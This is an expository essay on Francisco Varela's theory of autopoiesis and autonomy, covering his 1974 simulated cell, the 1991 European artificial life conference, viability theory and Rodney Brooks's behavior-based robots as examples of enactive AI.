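# Francisco Varela on artificial life, autonomous agents and behavior-based robotics

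## Self-production and the simulated cell of 1974

Francisco Varela (1946–2001) was a Chilean biologist and neuroscientist who spent much of his career in Paris. He held that living things are autonomous because they produce and maintain themselves, and he built one of the earliest computer models of that idea. He started from cellular automata, programs in which simple units on a grid change according to the states of their neighbors. Few people had heard of them at the time, he recalled in *The Emergent Self* (2001). Researchers in artificial life build systems with lifelike properties in software, robots or chemistry to learn how living systems work. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* dates the start of the field to the mid-1980s, about ten years after Varela's model.

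In robotics, a machine usually counts as autonomous if it has behavioral autonomy, meaning that it acts in the world without step-by-step control from outside. Varela had a more demanding definition, in which an autonomous system constitutes its own identity and thereby determines what matters to it. Later writers call this constitutive autonomy. A machine that acts by itself may not be autonomous in Varela's sense. His simulated cell is a good place to start on that question because it is small enough to check his idea particle by particle.

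### Self-production

Scientific definitions of life tend to be lists. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, Randall Beer distinguishes lists of material ingredients from lists of typical phenomena, such as metabolism, growth and replication. In their 1974 paper *Autopoiesis*, Varela, Humberto Maturana and Ricardo Uribe instead asked which relations among the parts make something a living unit, whatever the parts are.

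Their answer was autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which must in turn take part in that network and make it a distinct unit in the space where they exist. In a biological cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds those reactions together. The cell constantly replaces its matter while its organization stays the same, but if the network breaks down, the unit disintegrates.

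A ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, is not autopoietic. Some of its parts are proteins that ribosomes made, but its assembly depends on processes that it does not carry out. Varela, Maturana and Uribe call such systems allopoietic and count them as non-autonomous for this reason. The definition of autopoiesis does not require reproduction, because a unit has to exist before it can be reproduced, so a sterile cell can be as alive as a fertile one.

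This circular dependence, in which the system's processes depend on one another in a loop, is called operational closure. The system still exchanges matter and signals with its surroundings. A living cell has to, because it cannot keep replacing its parts without taking in material. The word "closure" misleads people by suggesting isolation, an idea Varela (1997) dismisses as nonsense in *Patterns of Life*.

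### The model

The 1974 model runs on a rectangular grid. At the start one or more positions hold a catalyst (K), and all the others hold substrate (S), the raw material. A third kind of particle, the link (L), appears only through the reactions. Steve Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes the three reactions like this:

- Production: K + 2S → K + L
- Bonding: Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁
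- Decay: L → 2S

A link forms when two substrate particles are next to each other and next to the catalyst. One particle becomes the link and the other leaves a hole, into which more substrate can move. Each catalyst produces at most one link per time step. Links that meet can bond into unbranched chains, but only at angles of 90 degrees or more, so a chain cannot fold tightly on itself. In each step, every link has the same probability of decaying, whether or not it belongs to a chain.

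The rules of motion matter as much as the reactions. A link in a chain does not move. Substrate moves only into holes, but it can cross a chain one link thick to reach one. Catalysts and free links push substrate aside or change places with it, and neither can cross a chain. A chain that closes into a ring around a catalyst is therefore a membrane that lets substrate in and keeps the catalyst and the links made inside from getting out.

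Battle follows one run of the original algorithm. The first link appears at time step 1 and the first bonds at step 3. By step 8 the chain nearly surrounds the catalyst, but the uppermost link cannot bond with the particle directly below it because the angle would be too sharp. That particle decays at step 16. The remaining links then bond again and close the ring, forming a membrane that nobody placed there and that no rule of the program specifies.

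If all the processes stopped at this point, the picture on the grid would stay the same, but Varela, Maturana and Uribe say that it would then show a crystal and not an autopoietic unit. The ring is autopoietic because links from inside keep replacing the ones that decay.

Decay also limits how large a cell can be. A closed ring with any space inside needs roughly ten links, and the 1974 paper reports that no structure is viable unless the decay probability stays below about .01 per step. At that limit, a ring of ten links breaks once every ten steps on average. A ring of twenty breaks once every five, but the catalyst inside works no faster.

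### A rupture and its repair

A cell might have ten links surrounding six positions in two rows of three, with one catalyst, two free links and some substrate inside. If the middle link of the upper wall decays, its two former partners are left with one bond each, and they are two positions apart, too far to bond with each other. (When the loose ends are neighbors, the program joins them at once and the wall becomes one link shorter.) The cell then has a hole through which the catalyst might drift out.

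The two free links are still moving at random inside the cell, where the membrane has kept them, and the catalyst is still producing more. If one of them reaches the gap, it bonds with both loose ends and closes the membrane. The cell then contains a different set of particles in the same organization.

Repair is not guaranteed. At a decay probability of .01, there is about a 9 percent chance in any given step that at least one of the nine remaining wall links decays, so a slow repair may come too late. No part of the program detects the damage or sends a link to the spot. Repair is likely only because an intact wall lets loose links build up close to wherever it next breaks.

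### The missing rule

The published rules do not produce this repair, at least not reliably. Barry McMullin (1997) studied the 1974 algorithm because he wanted to reprogram the model, and he found significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the results published with it. Varela gave him unpublished documentation and old FORTRAN IV source code. The code contained an interaction that was missing from every earlier description of the model.

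McMullin and Varela (1997) named this rule chain-based bond inhibition and concluded that the model's autopoietic behavior depends on it. The rule stops links from bonding when they are close to a chain. Under the published rules, a free link bonds with any suitable link it meets, and bonded links cannot move. In the example above, two free links in a space of six positions will meet and bond almost at once. When the wall breaks, nothing can fill the gap unless the bonded pair happens to lie right beside it. As the catalyst keeps working, the inside fills with short, immobile chains.

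Inhibition prevents this. All six inside positions touch the wall, so no bonds form there while the wall is intact. A link that has moved into the gap can bond, since its only neighbors in the wall are the two loose ends, which no longer count as chain links because each has just one bond.

*Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* (von Kamp 2002) describes the rule as blocking a bond between two links if at least one of them has a chain link, meaning a link with two bonds, in its neighborhood. Taken literally, this would also prevent the repair, because each loose end still has an intact wall link on its other side. The rule works as intended if only the free link's neighborhood counts. In a larger cell, it would also let links bond in the middle, away from the wall.

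For the new runs McMullin wrote a program called SCL, after substrate, catalyst and link. He set the original algorithm aside and kept only the general scheme of reactions, as he explains in a companion report (McMullin 1997). With the recovered rule, McMullin and Varela observed autopoietic organization that arose spontaneously and persisted, though von Kamp says only that SCL's cells seem to maintain themselves for a certain period.

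McMullin and Varela concluded that researchers should publish their complete software, and it is hard to disagree, since the gap in the description went uncorrected for 23 years. The episode does not show that the 1974 results were wrong, because an early version of the program did contain the rule. But it does show that the 1974 paper's list of indispensable properties for the components (specific interactions, linkage, mobility and decay) was one item short. The missing item is also another way in which the parts depend on the whole, because the wall keeps the spare links loose.

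Battle has since measured how strongly the wall affects the chemistry inside it, using a version of the model with continuous space instead of a grid. With bonding, his system held an average of 12.46 links over 30 minutes. When he deleted the bonding rule, so that no wall could form, the average rose to 17.56. The wall slows the supply of substrate to the catalyst, and so slows the production of the links that make up the wall. Battle also reports that, in a simplified numerical model, the number of links stays constant regardless of the initial amount of substrate. This is weaker evidence, because he wrote the feedback into the equations by making substrate cross the wall more slowly as the number of links increases.

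### What the cell does not make

A more serious objection is that nothing in the model produces a catalyst, although the cell does produce the links that form its wall. Varela, Maturana and Uribe allowed for this in the six-point key at the end of their paper, which is meant for deciding whether something is autopoietic. The sixth point admits components that the system does not produce, as long as they are permanent and necessary for producing the others. Von Kamp thinks this exception contradicts the circular production at the core of the definition, and concludes that the original cells are not autopoietic.

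The same difficulty arises under a rough formula for autopoiesis. *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis* (McMullin, 2000) proposes that autopoiesis is collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation. A network is collectively autocatalytic if the production of each member is catalyzed by at least one member. The 1974 network does not meet this condition, because no member catalyzes the production of the catalyst. Von Kamp later extended SCL so that its cells could reproduce, and accepted those cells as autopoietic, but still judged that autopoiesis alone does not give a high degree of autonomy.

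The 1974 cell seems to produce its own boundary but falls short of complete self-production, because it does not make its own catalyst as a bacterium makes its enzymes. It is also unclear whether the cell remains the same cell when its boundary ruptures. By the definition, a unit disintegrates when its network is disrupted, yet closing the hole counts as a repair only if the ruptured cell is still the same cell. McMullin noticed this problem too and, according to von Kamp, did not resolve it.

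### Environment and world

Varela saw the membrane repair as an example of how living things relate to everything around them. A gap in the membrane is just another arrangement of particles on the grid, but the cell's survival depends on repairing it. He makes the general argument in *Patterns of Life*, using the example of a bacterium swimming in a sugar gradient.

*Life and mind* (Thompson, 2004) describes how the bacterium tumbles until it happens to point in a direction in which its exposure to sugar increases, and then swims forward. Receptors in its membrane respond to the sugar, and rotating flagella propel the cell. Its sensing and its movement depend on each other. A chemist can describe all of this in terms of concentrations, membrane permeability and the mechanics of flagella. But sucrose is food only in relation to an organism whose metabolism uses it to keep going, so the chemist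 will not find the property of being food in the molecule itself.

Varela therefore distinguishes the environment from the world. The environment is the surroundings as an observer describes them, without reference to the organism. The world is the surroundings as they matter to the system, and it exists only together with that system. Without the bacterium, the gradient would still exist and obey the same laws, but nothing in it would be better or worse than anything else. Varela adds that the organism cannot make up its world at will, because the world is built on the regularities of the environment.

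This is the root of what he called enaction, the view that cognition is embodied action that brings forth a world, rather than the representation of a world given in advance. On this view, cognition starts with bacteria, long before there are brains. According to Thompson, the philosopher Margaret Boden objected that this confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson replies that adaptation is only the background condition of staying alive, whereas cognition is the activity that maintains this condition by making sense of the surroundings. This distinction will not persuade anyone who wants to reserve the word "cognition" for something only some living things have, and part of the dispute is surely about the word.

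The simulated cell has very little of this. Its wall cannot move, so the cell cannot swim toward substrate or away from anything. It maintains itself with almost no behavior, whereas a mobile robot typically can act but does little to maintain itself.

### Simulation and living systems

Varela did not believe that his program was alive, or that a better one would be. He wrote in *Patterns of Life* that there can be no disembodied theory of life, and that simulation "can only be a help, not a reconstitution." His reason was that an organism's identity is inseparable from its history of coupling with its surroundings. He set himself apart from functionalists in artificial life, who count it as progress whenever an artificial system reproduces a property of living things.

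This position is compatible with the one he took in 1974, though it can look like a retreat. He and his coauthors wrote then that the grid cells satisfy the autopoietic organization and that any space may stand in for physical space. But Von Kamp points out that Maturana and Varela had reserved the word "living" for autopoiesis in physical space, so a cell on a grid could be autopoietic without being alive. Boden reads the theory the same way in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, as allowing artificial life made of biochemicals but not life in software alone.

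*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) goes further, arguing that no purely computational process can realize self-production, because what a physical process computes depends on an observer's interpretation, whereas a cell produces itself whether or not anyone interprets it. The argument depends on its premise about computation, which a functionalist will reject. Von Kamp cites the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee's view that evidence cannot settle the matter, because the answer depends on how much abstraction one is willing to accept. That seems right for software, but less so for chemistry, where there are actual molecules to examine.

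Varela expected artificial autopoiesis to come from chemistry. The 1974 paper proposed looking for a liposome, a small bubble of fatty molecules, whose membrane components come from reactions that run only under the conditions inside it. By 1992 the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi's group had made reverse micelles, droplets of water enclosed by a layer of surfactant, in which a reaction in the water produces more of the surfactant. Varela thought such systems could come close to a minimal autopoietic system.

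Researchers continue to develop models, some more exact and others more physically detailed. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) studies a system even simpler than Varela's, the glider in John Conway's Game of Life, a pattern of five "on" cells that travels across a grid. The paper treats the surrounding layer of "off" cells as the glider's membrane, which is debatable, as Battle finds no clear structural boundary in such patterns. Because the glider is so simple, the paper can give a rigorous account of its viability, meaning the limits within which it continues to exist. One can determine which configurations destroy the glider when it runs into them and which it survives. Nobody can yet do this for a real cell, but the paper lays out a path from the glider toward one, through richer automata and simulated protocells.

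*Protocellular energetics* (2025) models a minimal living system and accounts for the free energy of every step in a simple life cycle: the metabolic reactions, the self-assembly of components, and the bending and splitting of the membrane. Varela's grid does not include energy, so links form and decay at fixed odds without using any. Critics have long complained that artificial chemistries of this kind ignore thermodynamics.

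## The 1991 Paris conference and its program for artificial life

By 1991, seventeen years after the simulated cell, artificial life had a name, a series of American workshops and a manifesto by the computer scientist Christopher Langton, who had organized the first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987. In *God's Heart and the Stuff of Life*, the philosopher Isabelle Stengers (2000) quotes his ultimate goal for the field, "to extract the logical form of living systems." Langton thought this form did not depend on what a system was made of, so both a program and a cell could have it.

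Varela organized the first European Conference on Artificial Life in Paris in 1991 with Paul Bourgine, a professor of artificial intelligence, and Hugues Bersini, an engineer at the Free University of Brussels. Stengers says that many European researchers, including Varela, started from the failure of artificial intelligence research to achieve its aims. They concluded that a system needs a body to cope with ambiguous situations, rather than just reason about situations that someone has already described for it.

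### What the introduction asks for

Bourgine and Varela wrote the introduction to the proceedings, *Toward a Practice of Autonomous Systems* (1992). The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt quotes their definition of artificial life as a research program about autonomous systems and their "specific modes of viability." The definition covers any autonomous system, natural or artificial, and does not mention computers or likeness to familiar organisms.

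Bourgine and Varela used "autonomy" to mean the capacity of living things to exist, to assert their existence and to bring forth a world that matters to them "without being pre-digested in advance." A robot's world is pre-digested if, for example, a programmer gives it a map with the obstacles and targets already labeled. In a longer excerpt that the literary scholar Katherine Hayles quotes in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, they apply the word both to a system's actions and to the way it gives its world significance. They expected this conceptual work to proceed alongside the building of autonomous agents, and they seem to have assumed that engineers working on behavioral autonomy would also contribute to constitutive autonomy.

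The introduction also contains a "Closure Thesis", which states that every autonomous system is operationally closed. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, present this alongside Varela's 1979 definition, in which the processes of an autonomous system depend on one another for their generation and together form a recognizable unit. A thermostat and a heater also form a loop, but they do not qualify because neither produces the other. A nervous system might qualify, because the definition no longer requires a membrane or the production of chemical components. If closure defines autonomy, as it did for Varela in 1979, the thesis is true by definition, and the main task is to find the loop in a given system.

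In the introduction, Hildebrandt names three capacities that make up autonomy: viability, abduction and adaptability. A viable system responds to unpredictable changes in a way that preserves its organization. In logic, abduction is the step from a puzzling observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In living systems, it means producing responses that might keep the system whole when something unexpected happens. The bacterium in the sugar gradient does this in a rudimentary way when it tumbles. Adaptability means that the resulting internal changes fit the challenge without destroying the system's identity.

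Hayles sees a shift in emphasis from Maturana here, though not an absolute break. She thinks the important point for Bourgine and Varela is that a system's organization can transform itself. On Hildebrandt's reading, the structure changes so that the organization can stay the same. Hildebrandt's reading fits better with *Patterns of Life*, where Varela wrote soon afterwards that the autopoietic organization remains invariant for as long as the system exists.

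Bourgine and Varela traced the field back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and especially to two devices from the late 1940s. Grey Walter's electronic tortoise was a small wheeled robot that steered by light and touch and could return to its hutch to recharge. Ross Ashby's homeostat consisted of four connected electrical units and had no model of disturbances or plan for dealing with them. When a disturbance pushed one unit outside its limits, a switch kept changing that unit's settings at random until the whole machine was stable again.

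Bourgine and Varela also warned the field against becoming "a mere fashionable buzz word" or a fascination with technical wizardry that lacks direction. Students of autonomy had mostly metaphors rather than the well-developed theory that control engineers had, but Bourgine and Varela thought that theoretical and engineering progress on those metaphors was now quite possible.

### Viability

The clearest candidate for such progress was viability, because it has a simple mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, and let V be the set of states in which the system can continue to exist. The system stays viable if

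x(t) ∈ V for every t ≥ 0,

which means that its state never leaves the permitted set. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a theory of such constraints, and Bersini (1992), in *Reinforcement learning and recruitment mechanism for adaptive distributed control*, cites his work.

Suppose a robot can store 100 units of charge, uses 2 units per meter, and breaks down permanently if its charge falls below 10. V then contains every state with a charge of at least 10. At a distance of d meters from its charger, however, the robot needs at least 10 + 2d units to get back. If it is 20 meters away with 46 units left, it is still in V, but it needs 50 units, and its charge will drop to 10 when it is 2 meters short of the charger. The states from which the robot can still reach the charger without leaving V form a smaller set, which Aubin called the viability kernel. To stay in this set,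 a fully charged robot that drives straight out from the charger has to turn around after 22.5 meters, with 55 units left.

Suppose the robot's goal is to deliver a parcel 30 meters away. If it arrives with 40 units left, it has succeeded, even though it will break down halfway home. The viability constraint rules out this trip but places almost no limits on what the robot does instead. It can explore, circle the charger or never leave it. A goal specifies a state to reach and an optimum specifies the best course of action, whereas viability only excludes courses that end in breakdown, and it applies for as long as the system exists.

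An engineer can turn viability into a goal by giving the robot a point for every second it spends in V, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The source of the limits matters more for Varela's idea of autonomy. Someone chose the robot's limit of 10 units, or at least chose the battery. In the simulated cell, the highest rate of membrane decay that the cell can survive follows from how fast the catalyst replaces links.

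Bourgine later defined cognition in terms of viability. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, a course description, he calls a system cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint. He adds that a system can be cognitive without being autopoietic. The robot above would be such a system if it measured its charge and its distance and turned back in time. Varela is unlikely to have accepted this, because he regarded cognition as part of what any living cell does to maintain itself.

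### The papers

The contents list of Varela and Bourgine (1992), *Toward a Practice of Autonomous Systems*, has 56 papers. Going by their titles, about 13 deal with single robots or simulated animals and how to control them, starting with Rodney Brooks's "Artificial Life and Real Robots." Seven are about groups, including ant colonies, teams of robots and financial markets. About 14 develop methods of search and learning, mostly genetic algorithms and neural networks, and eight model evolution itself, for example the origin of sex. The remaining 14 cover philosophy, history, biology and art, and include one on computing inspired by the liver. Several papers fit two of these categories.

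Nine of the paper titles contain "genetic," and none contains "autopoiesis," "closure" or "viability." Titles are a crude measure, and a few papers, such as John Stewart's "Life = Cognition," are close in spirit to the introduction. But most of the 1991 papers seem to be about building controllers or improving algorithms. Some of the organizers later remembered the meeting differently. A notice for the twentieth-anniversary conference, posted on *Francisco Varela legacy (2001-2011)* (2011), describes the first two European conferences as centered mainly on theoretical biology and the physics of complex systems.

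The volume also included a rival definition of the field. In *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life*, Bedau (1992) describes artificial life as the attempt to devise and study computational models of the processes characteristic of living systems, such as self-organization, reproduction, metabolism and evolution. He says that the field depends on the hypothesis that fairly simple models can capture the essential principles of life, and stresses that it is not guaranteed to be true. He presents autopoiesis as one of several proposed definitions of life. He leaves open whether a perfect simulation of life would be alive.

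### An immune network and a genetic algorithm

Bersini's contribution, "Immune Network and Adaptive Control," grew out of work he had begun with Varela. The biological starting point of that work was Niels Jerne's network theory, in which antibodies react to one another as well as to foreign molecules. The immunologist Nelson Vaz introduced Varela to the theory in the late 1970s, according to Świątczak (2019). Varela took it to mean that the immune system is more than a defense. He pointed out in *The Emergent Self* that mice raised without external challenges have normal immune systems, although a pure defense system with nothing to fight should shrink away. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman admired this work but was not sure that the immune system had evolved for the reason Varela gave.

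Bersini and Varela (1991), in *Hints for adaptive problem solving gleaned from immune networks*, describe the immune system as satisfying internal viability constraints in addition to external ones, such as a fixed set of objectives. They treat adaptability, creativity and memory as side effects of its tendency to remain self-consistent. An engineer following this view would want a controller that preserves its own coherence and becomes good at its task as a side effect.

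*The Endogenous Double Plasticity of the Immune Network*, a later chapter by Bersini, describes how such a controller could change. The controller continually adjusts its parameters and, at longer intervals, changes its structure by adding new elements and removing redundant ones. The way the parameters change determines when the structure should change, so the network's own behavior guides its growth, rather than an outside criterion. Changes are chosen by collective rules, such as helping the weakest elements or filling gaps.

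Suppose the robot with the charger is often 15 meters away from it, sometimes on tiles, where it uses 2 units of energy per meter, and sometimes on carpet, where it uses 3. To get home it needs 40 units on tiles and 55 on carpet. If it has a single threshold for turning back, the threshold rises each time the robot barely makes it home over carpet and falls each time it returns too early over tiles. A threshold that never settles is a sign that one rule is covering two different conditions, and the controller can respond by adding a second rule for carpet, without being told that there are two kinds of floor.

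Bersini reports that his principles seem to have a positive effect in three ordinary engineering tasks: classification with neural networks, reinforcement learning (learning from reward) in autonomous agents, and the control of chaotic systems. In 1991 he and Varela called their attitude "largely pragmatic" and said that the great difficulty was to locate the boundary where biological reality has to give way to directed design. That boundary is easy to see in the charger example, where the controller determines when to add a rule but the designer has defined what counts as a breakdown.

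Elsewhere in the volume, the designers decided what counted as success. A genetic algorithm starts with a random population of bit strings, scores each string with a fitness function, copies the better ones more often, and varies the copies by mutation (flipping bits) and crossover (swapping segments between two strings). In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) asked when crossover helps. Their fitness function for 64-bit strings awards 8 points for each of eight blocks made up entirely of 1s. It adds 16 points for each complete pair of neighboring blocks, 32 for each complete half of the string, and 64 for the whole string. The best string, all 1s, therefore scores 64 + 64 + 64 + 64 = 256.

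With crossover, the algorithm needed 590 generations on average to find this string, against 1,022 without it. Hillclimbing, which improves a single string step by step, never found it in 50 runs. Surprisingly, the average fell to 427 generations when Mitchell and her colleagues removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, which they had intended as stepping stones. With the bonuses, a string with one complete pair scored 32 points, while a string with a single block scored only 8. Copies of the first string therefore took over the population within a few generations, along with whatever zeros it had elsewhere, and useful blocks in other strings died out.

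Mitchell and colleagues did good experimental work that corrected a common belief about how genetic algorithms succeed, but it has little to do with autonomy in Varela's sense. They knew the right answer in advance, and a string of ones scores better than a string of zeros only because they wrote the function that way. A low score removes a string from the population, but the string does nothing to keep itself going. They were aware of how far this is from biology, and ended by asking how function optimization relates to adaptation and evolution. Bersini's work comes much closer to what the introduction describes, though even there the system maintains itself in order to perform a task that someone else set.

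### Two propositions and two predictions

In 1993 Varela restated the program in his keynote to the second European conference, in Brussels, and he published the talk in 1997 as *Patterns of Life*. He first proposed that an organism is fundamentally a process of constituting an identity. By identity he meant a kind of coherence, without any psychological overtones, that arises from operational closure and needs no central controller. He then proposed that this identity is the point of reference for the organism's interactions, so things can be good or bad only for something that has an identity to maintain.

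These claims form an argument about meaning. If significance exists only from the perspective of a self-constituting system, then nobody can install it from outside, and organisms are autonomous rather than "heteronomously directed," or governed by something else. Varela applied the same argument to animals with brains. There the closed network consists of neurons that link sensing to movement, and the identity is that of a body moving through space. For example, he noted that fishes, birds, mammals and insects have color spaces with different numbers of dimensions. So although light obeys the same physics for all of them, each group has brought forth its own world of color, rather than simply seeing the same colors in finer or coarser detail.

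Varela drew two conclusions that he called falsifiable. The first is that nobody will adequately understand a level of life before identifying the mechanism that produces identity at that level, and that all functionalist approaches will therefore fail. The second is that there can be no disembodied theory of life.

Varela distinguished his position from three others. One is functionalism, which relies heavily on simulation and which he ascribed to Langton and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The label fits Langton reasonably well, since he looked for a logical form that does not depend on its material, as a functionalist would. Physicalists try to explain life and mind through a physical or molecular description, as Roger Penrose did when he used quantum mechanics to explain consciousness. Anti-naturalists, among whom Varela counted the dualist John Eccles and the philosopher Thomas Nagel,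 think that life and mind cannot be defined scientifically.

### Langton's objection

Langton raised his own objection in the comments on Varela's chapter in John Brockman's *The Third Culture* (1995). He already knew self-organization from biology and physics, and could not see what he gained by translating it into the language of autopoiesis. A friend had pointed out to him that replacing "autopoietic system" with "living system" throughout one of Varela's papers would change nothing, except that several statements would become tautologies.

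The substitution proves less than Langton thought. Varela proposed that being alive consists in autopoiesis, at least for cells, so the two terms should be interchangeable in his papers, just as "H₂O" and "water" are in a chemist's. The tautologies occur where he was stating his definition. Outside his papers the substitution soon fails. Hayles describes Tierra, a program by the biologist Thomas Ray in which pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processing time. Ray started with one "ancestor" of 80 bytes. After one night he found an ecology that included parasites of 45 bytes, which had lost their copying instructions and used those of their hosts. Ray wrote of introducing the natural form and process of life into an artificial medium. If one replaces "living" with "autopoietic" here, the claim becomes very doubtful, because Tierra's creatures do not have to rebuild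 themselves to persist, and the software that runs them allots their memory and processing time.

Autopoiesis also had at least one practical effect. Kauffman recalls in the same book that after hearing Maturana in 1983 he returned to work he had put aside on autocatalytic sets of molecules. He considered these sets the clearest formal example of what Maturana and Varela meant. But he said that experimental biologists would not see what experiment to do next, which is close to Langton's complaint. Montévil and Mossio (2015) see merit in the concept but argue that it leaves closure too vague, because it does not specify which constituents take part, at what level closure occurs, or how closure relates to the flow of matter and energy through the system.

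Varela's two predictions do not solve this problem. A single functionalist success would refute the first, but what counts as a success depends on the word "adequately." Suppose a program predicted every measurable response of a bacterium, but nobody had identified the closed loop that makes the bacterium a unit. Langton could call that understanding, and Varela could reply that it was not adequate. The prediction would be a real test only if the two had agreed beforehand on what would count as success. The second prediction has the same problem, because it depends on what counts as a "theory of life."

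A better answer to Langton comes from the 1974 simulated cell. Under the published rules a membrane can still form, which would have satisfied anyone who only wanted to see a lifelike shape on the grid. The fault appears when one checks whether the cell keeps repairing itself. A functionalist who counted self-repair among the lifelike properties would also have found it, but in this case that criterion came from the theory of autopoiesis.

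## Brooks's robots as an example of enactive AI

The first paper in the 1992 proceedings is by Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Varela already admired Brooks's robots and, with the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, had presented them as an example of enaction in engineering in a book published the year of the Paris conference. In Brooks's approach, which became known as behavior-based robotics, the builder assembles a robot from parallel behaviors that each link sensing to action, with no central model of the world.

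### Layers

Most robots of the time worked in stages. A perception module turned sensor readings into a symbolic description of the surroundings, a central system used it to make a plan, and another module turned the plan into movement. None of these modules produced behavior alone. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) also objected that the right description depends on the task. In a classic AI puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program describes the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten.

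Brooks divided the robot by activity instead. Each layer runs from sensors to motors and produces some behavior by itself. He built the lowest layer first, tested it on a real robot, then added the next layer without changing the one below. He called this the subsumption architecture.

A layer consists of small finite state machines, which change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. They send each other messages along wires. A higher layer can inhibit a wire, which blocks the messages on it, or suppress it, which replaces them with the higher layer's own. Either effect lasts two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds in most of the robots. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the lower layer therefore takes over again almost at once.

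### Past an obstacle

Brooks's first robot of this kind was called Allen. It had sonar sensors and odometry, which uses the turning of a robot's wheels to estimate how far it has traveled. Its lowest layer, avoid, treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and added these forces together. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then scurried away. A separate reflex halted the robot if something was directly ahead while it was moving forward. The second layer, wander, generated a new random heading about every ten seconds. The third, explore, used the sonars to find a distant place and generated a heading toward it.

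Suppose that Allen is crossing a room toward a far doorway, and a box stands 1 meter away, ahead and to the right. The explore layer is suppressing the random heading from the wander layer and sending its own, which acts as a pull of strength 1 straight ahead. The avoid layer is computing the push from the box. If this push has half the strength of the pull and points backward and to the left, the sum might be

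(1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, 0.3),

where the first number is motion forward and the second is motion to the left. Allen veers about 27 degrees to the left. If the box were 2 meters away in the same direction, the push would be a quarter as strong and Allen would turn by only about 5 degrees.

The sum suppresses the command the avoid layer would have sent on its own, which was to move away from the box. In this sense the higher layer overrides the lower one. But the sum still includes the push from the box, which grows as Allen gets closer, so the lower layer has the most influence where a collision is likely. If someone steps right in front of Allen, the halt reflex stops it whatever the higher layers are sending.

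The avoid layer sends none of this information to the explore layer, which relies only on odometry. When the odometry shows that Allen has left its course, the explore layer sends a corrected heading. The push fades once the box is behind the robot, and Allen heads for the doorway without the program having identified a box or planned a route around one.

### The reading in *The Embodied Mind*

In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch (1991) discuss Brooks to answer an impatient reader who wants to know what difference enaction makes to people who build things. They quote at length from his paper "Intelligence without Representation" and pick out two features of his robots as especially significant. First, the robots' layers contain no representations, and each layer makes evident the aspects of the robot's world relevant to it. Second, the robots have no central system, so the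 layers act on their own, and only an observer attributes an overall purpose to the robot.

Another MIT robot, Herbert, illustrates the point about purpose better than Allen does. Herbert wandered through offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its behaviors did not communicate with one another internally. The arm's behaviors monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped, which happened once the can finder had lined the robot up with a can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. No part of its program contained the goal of finding cans, though anyone watching would say that Herbert was looking for them.

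Brooks did not give his complete robots, which he called "Creatures," specific goals or plans in the classical way. For Varela, Thompson and Rosch, this fitted their view that cognition has to be viable rather than optimal, and they wrote that the Creatures are viable in any world from the moment someone switches them on. That claim is too generous, since the robot Allen depended on a computer that it did not carry. Attila, a walking robot under construction in 1990, was expected to walk for about 30 minutes and then recharge from solar cells for four and a half hours. When Brooks (1993) described the work in *Physical Artificial Life*, survival for months at a time was still only a goal, and he wanted the machines to perform "useful or pleasing tasks" while they survived.

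Varela and his coauthors nevertheless called the work a "fully enactive approach to AI" and one of the most promising avenues of research, though they admitted that its proponents did not use the term "enactive." The word "fully" is hard to defend even on the book's own terms. A few pages earlier, they wrote that in enactive cognitive science a process like evolution replaces task-oriented design. By evolution they meant what they called natural drift, which keeps whatever is viable and does not push toward an optimum. Allen and Herbert had no such history, because people designed and debugged their layers by hand.

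### Maps and partial models

The claim about representations also needs qualifying. Brooks himself used the phrase "internal representation" for the repulsive forces in Allen's lowest layer. A later robot, Toto, even had a map. Whenever Toto detected a new landmark, such as a wall, corridor or cluttered area, an unused behavior became assigned to that place and linked to the behaviors for neighboring places. A person could choose a destination by pressing a button on the robot. Activation spread from the destination through the links and guided Toto there, although no part of the robot held the whole route.

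In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks writes that recent work had demonstrated representations, plans and goals, among other things, though not in their traditional form. He also complained that critics had misread him, and some of his admirers seem to have done the same. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with the same title as his paper, quotes his reply that he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals inside the machine, but that a robot could have "partial models of the world."

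Toto's map does less damage to the enactive reading than one might expect, because Varela objected to the representation of a world given in advance, and Toto built its map from places it had visited. But its designers had decided beforehand that the world would consist of walls, corridors and clutter, so by the standard Varela and Bourgine set in their introduction, Toto's world was partly pre-digested.

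### Brooks's own reasons

Brooks had no philosophical program. He recalled introducing the subsumption architecture with the explicit goal of building mobile robots with long-term autonomy, and said his group came to use the word "creature" later. In "Intelligence without Representation" he distinguished his approach from connectionism (the modeling of cognition with neural networks), rule-based programs and hermeneutics (the philosophy of interpretation). He said it rested purely on engineering considerations, though philosophers were free to use it as an example for any position.

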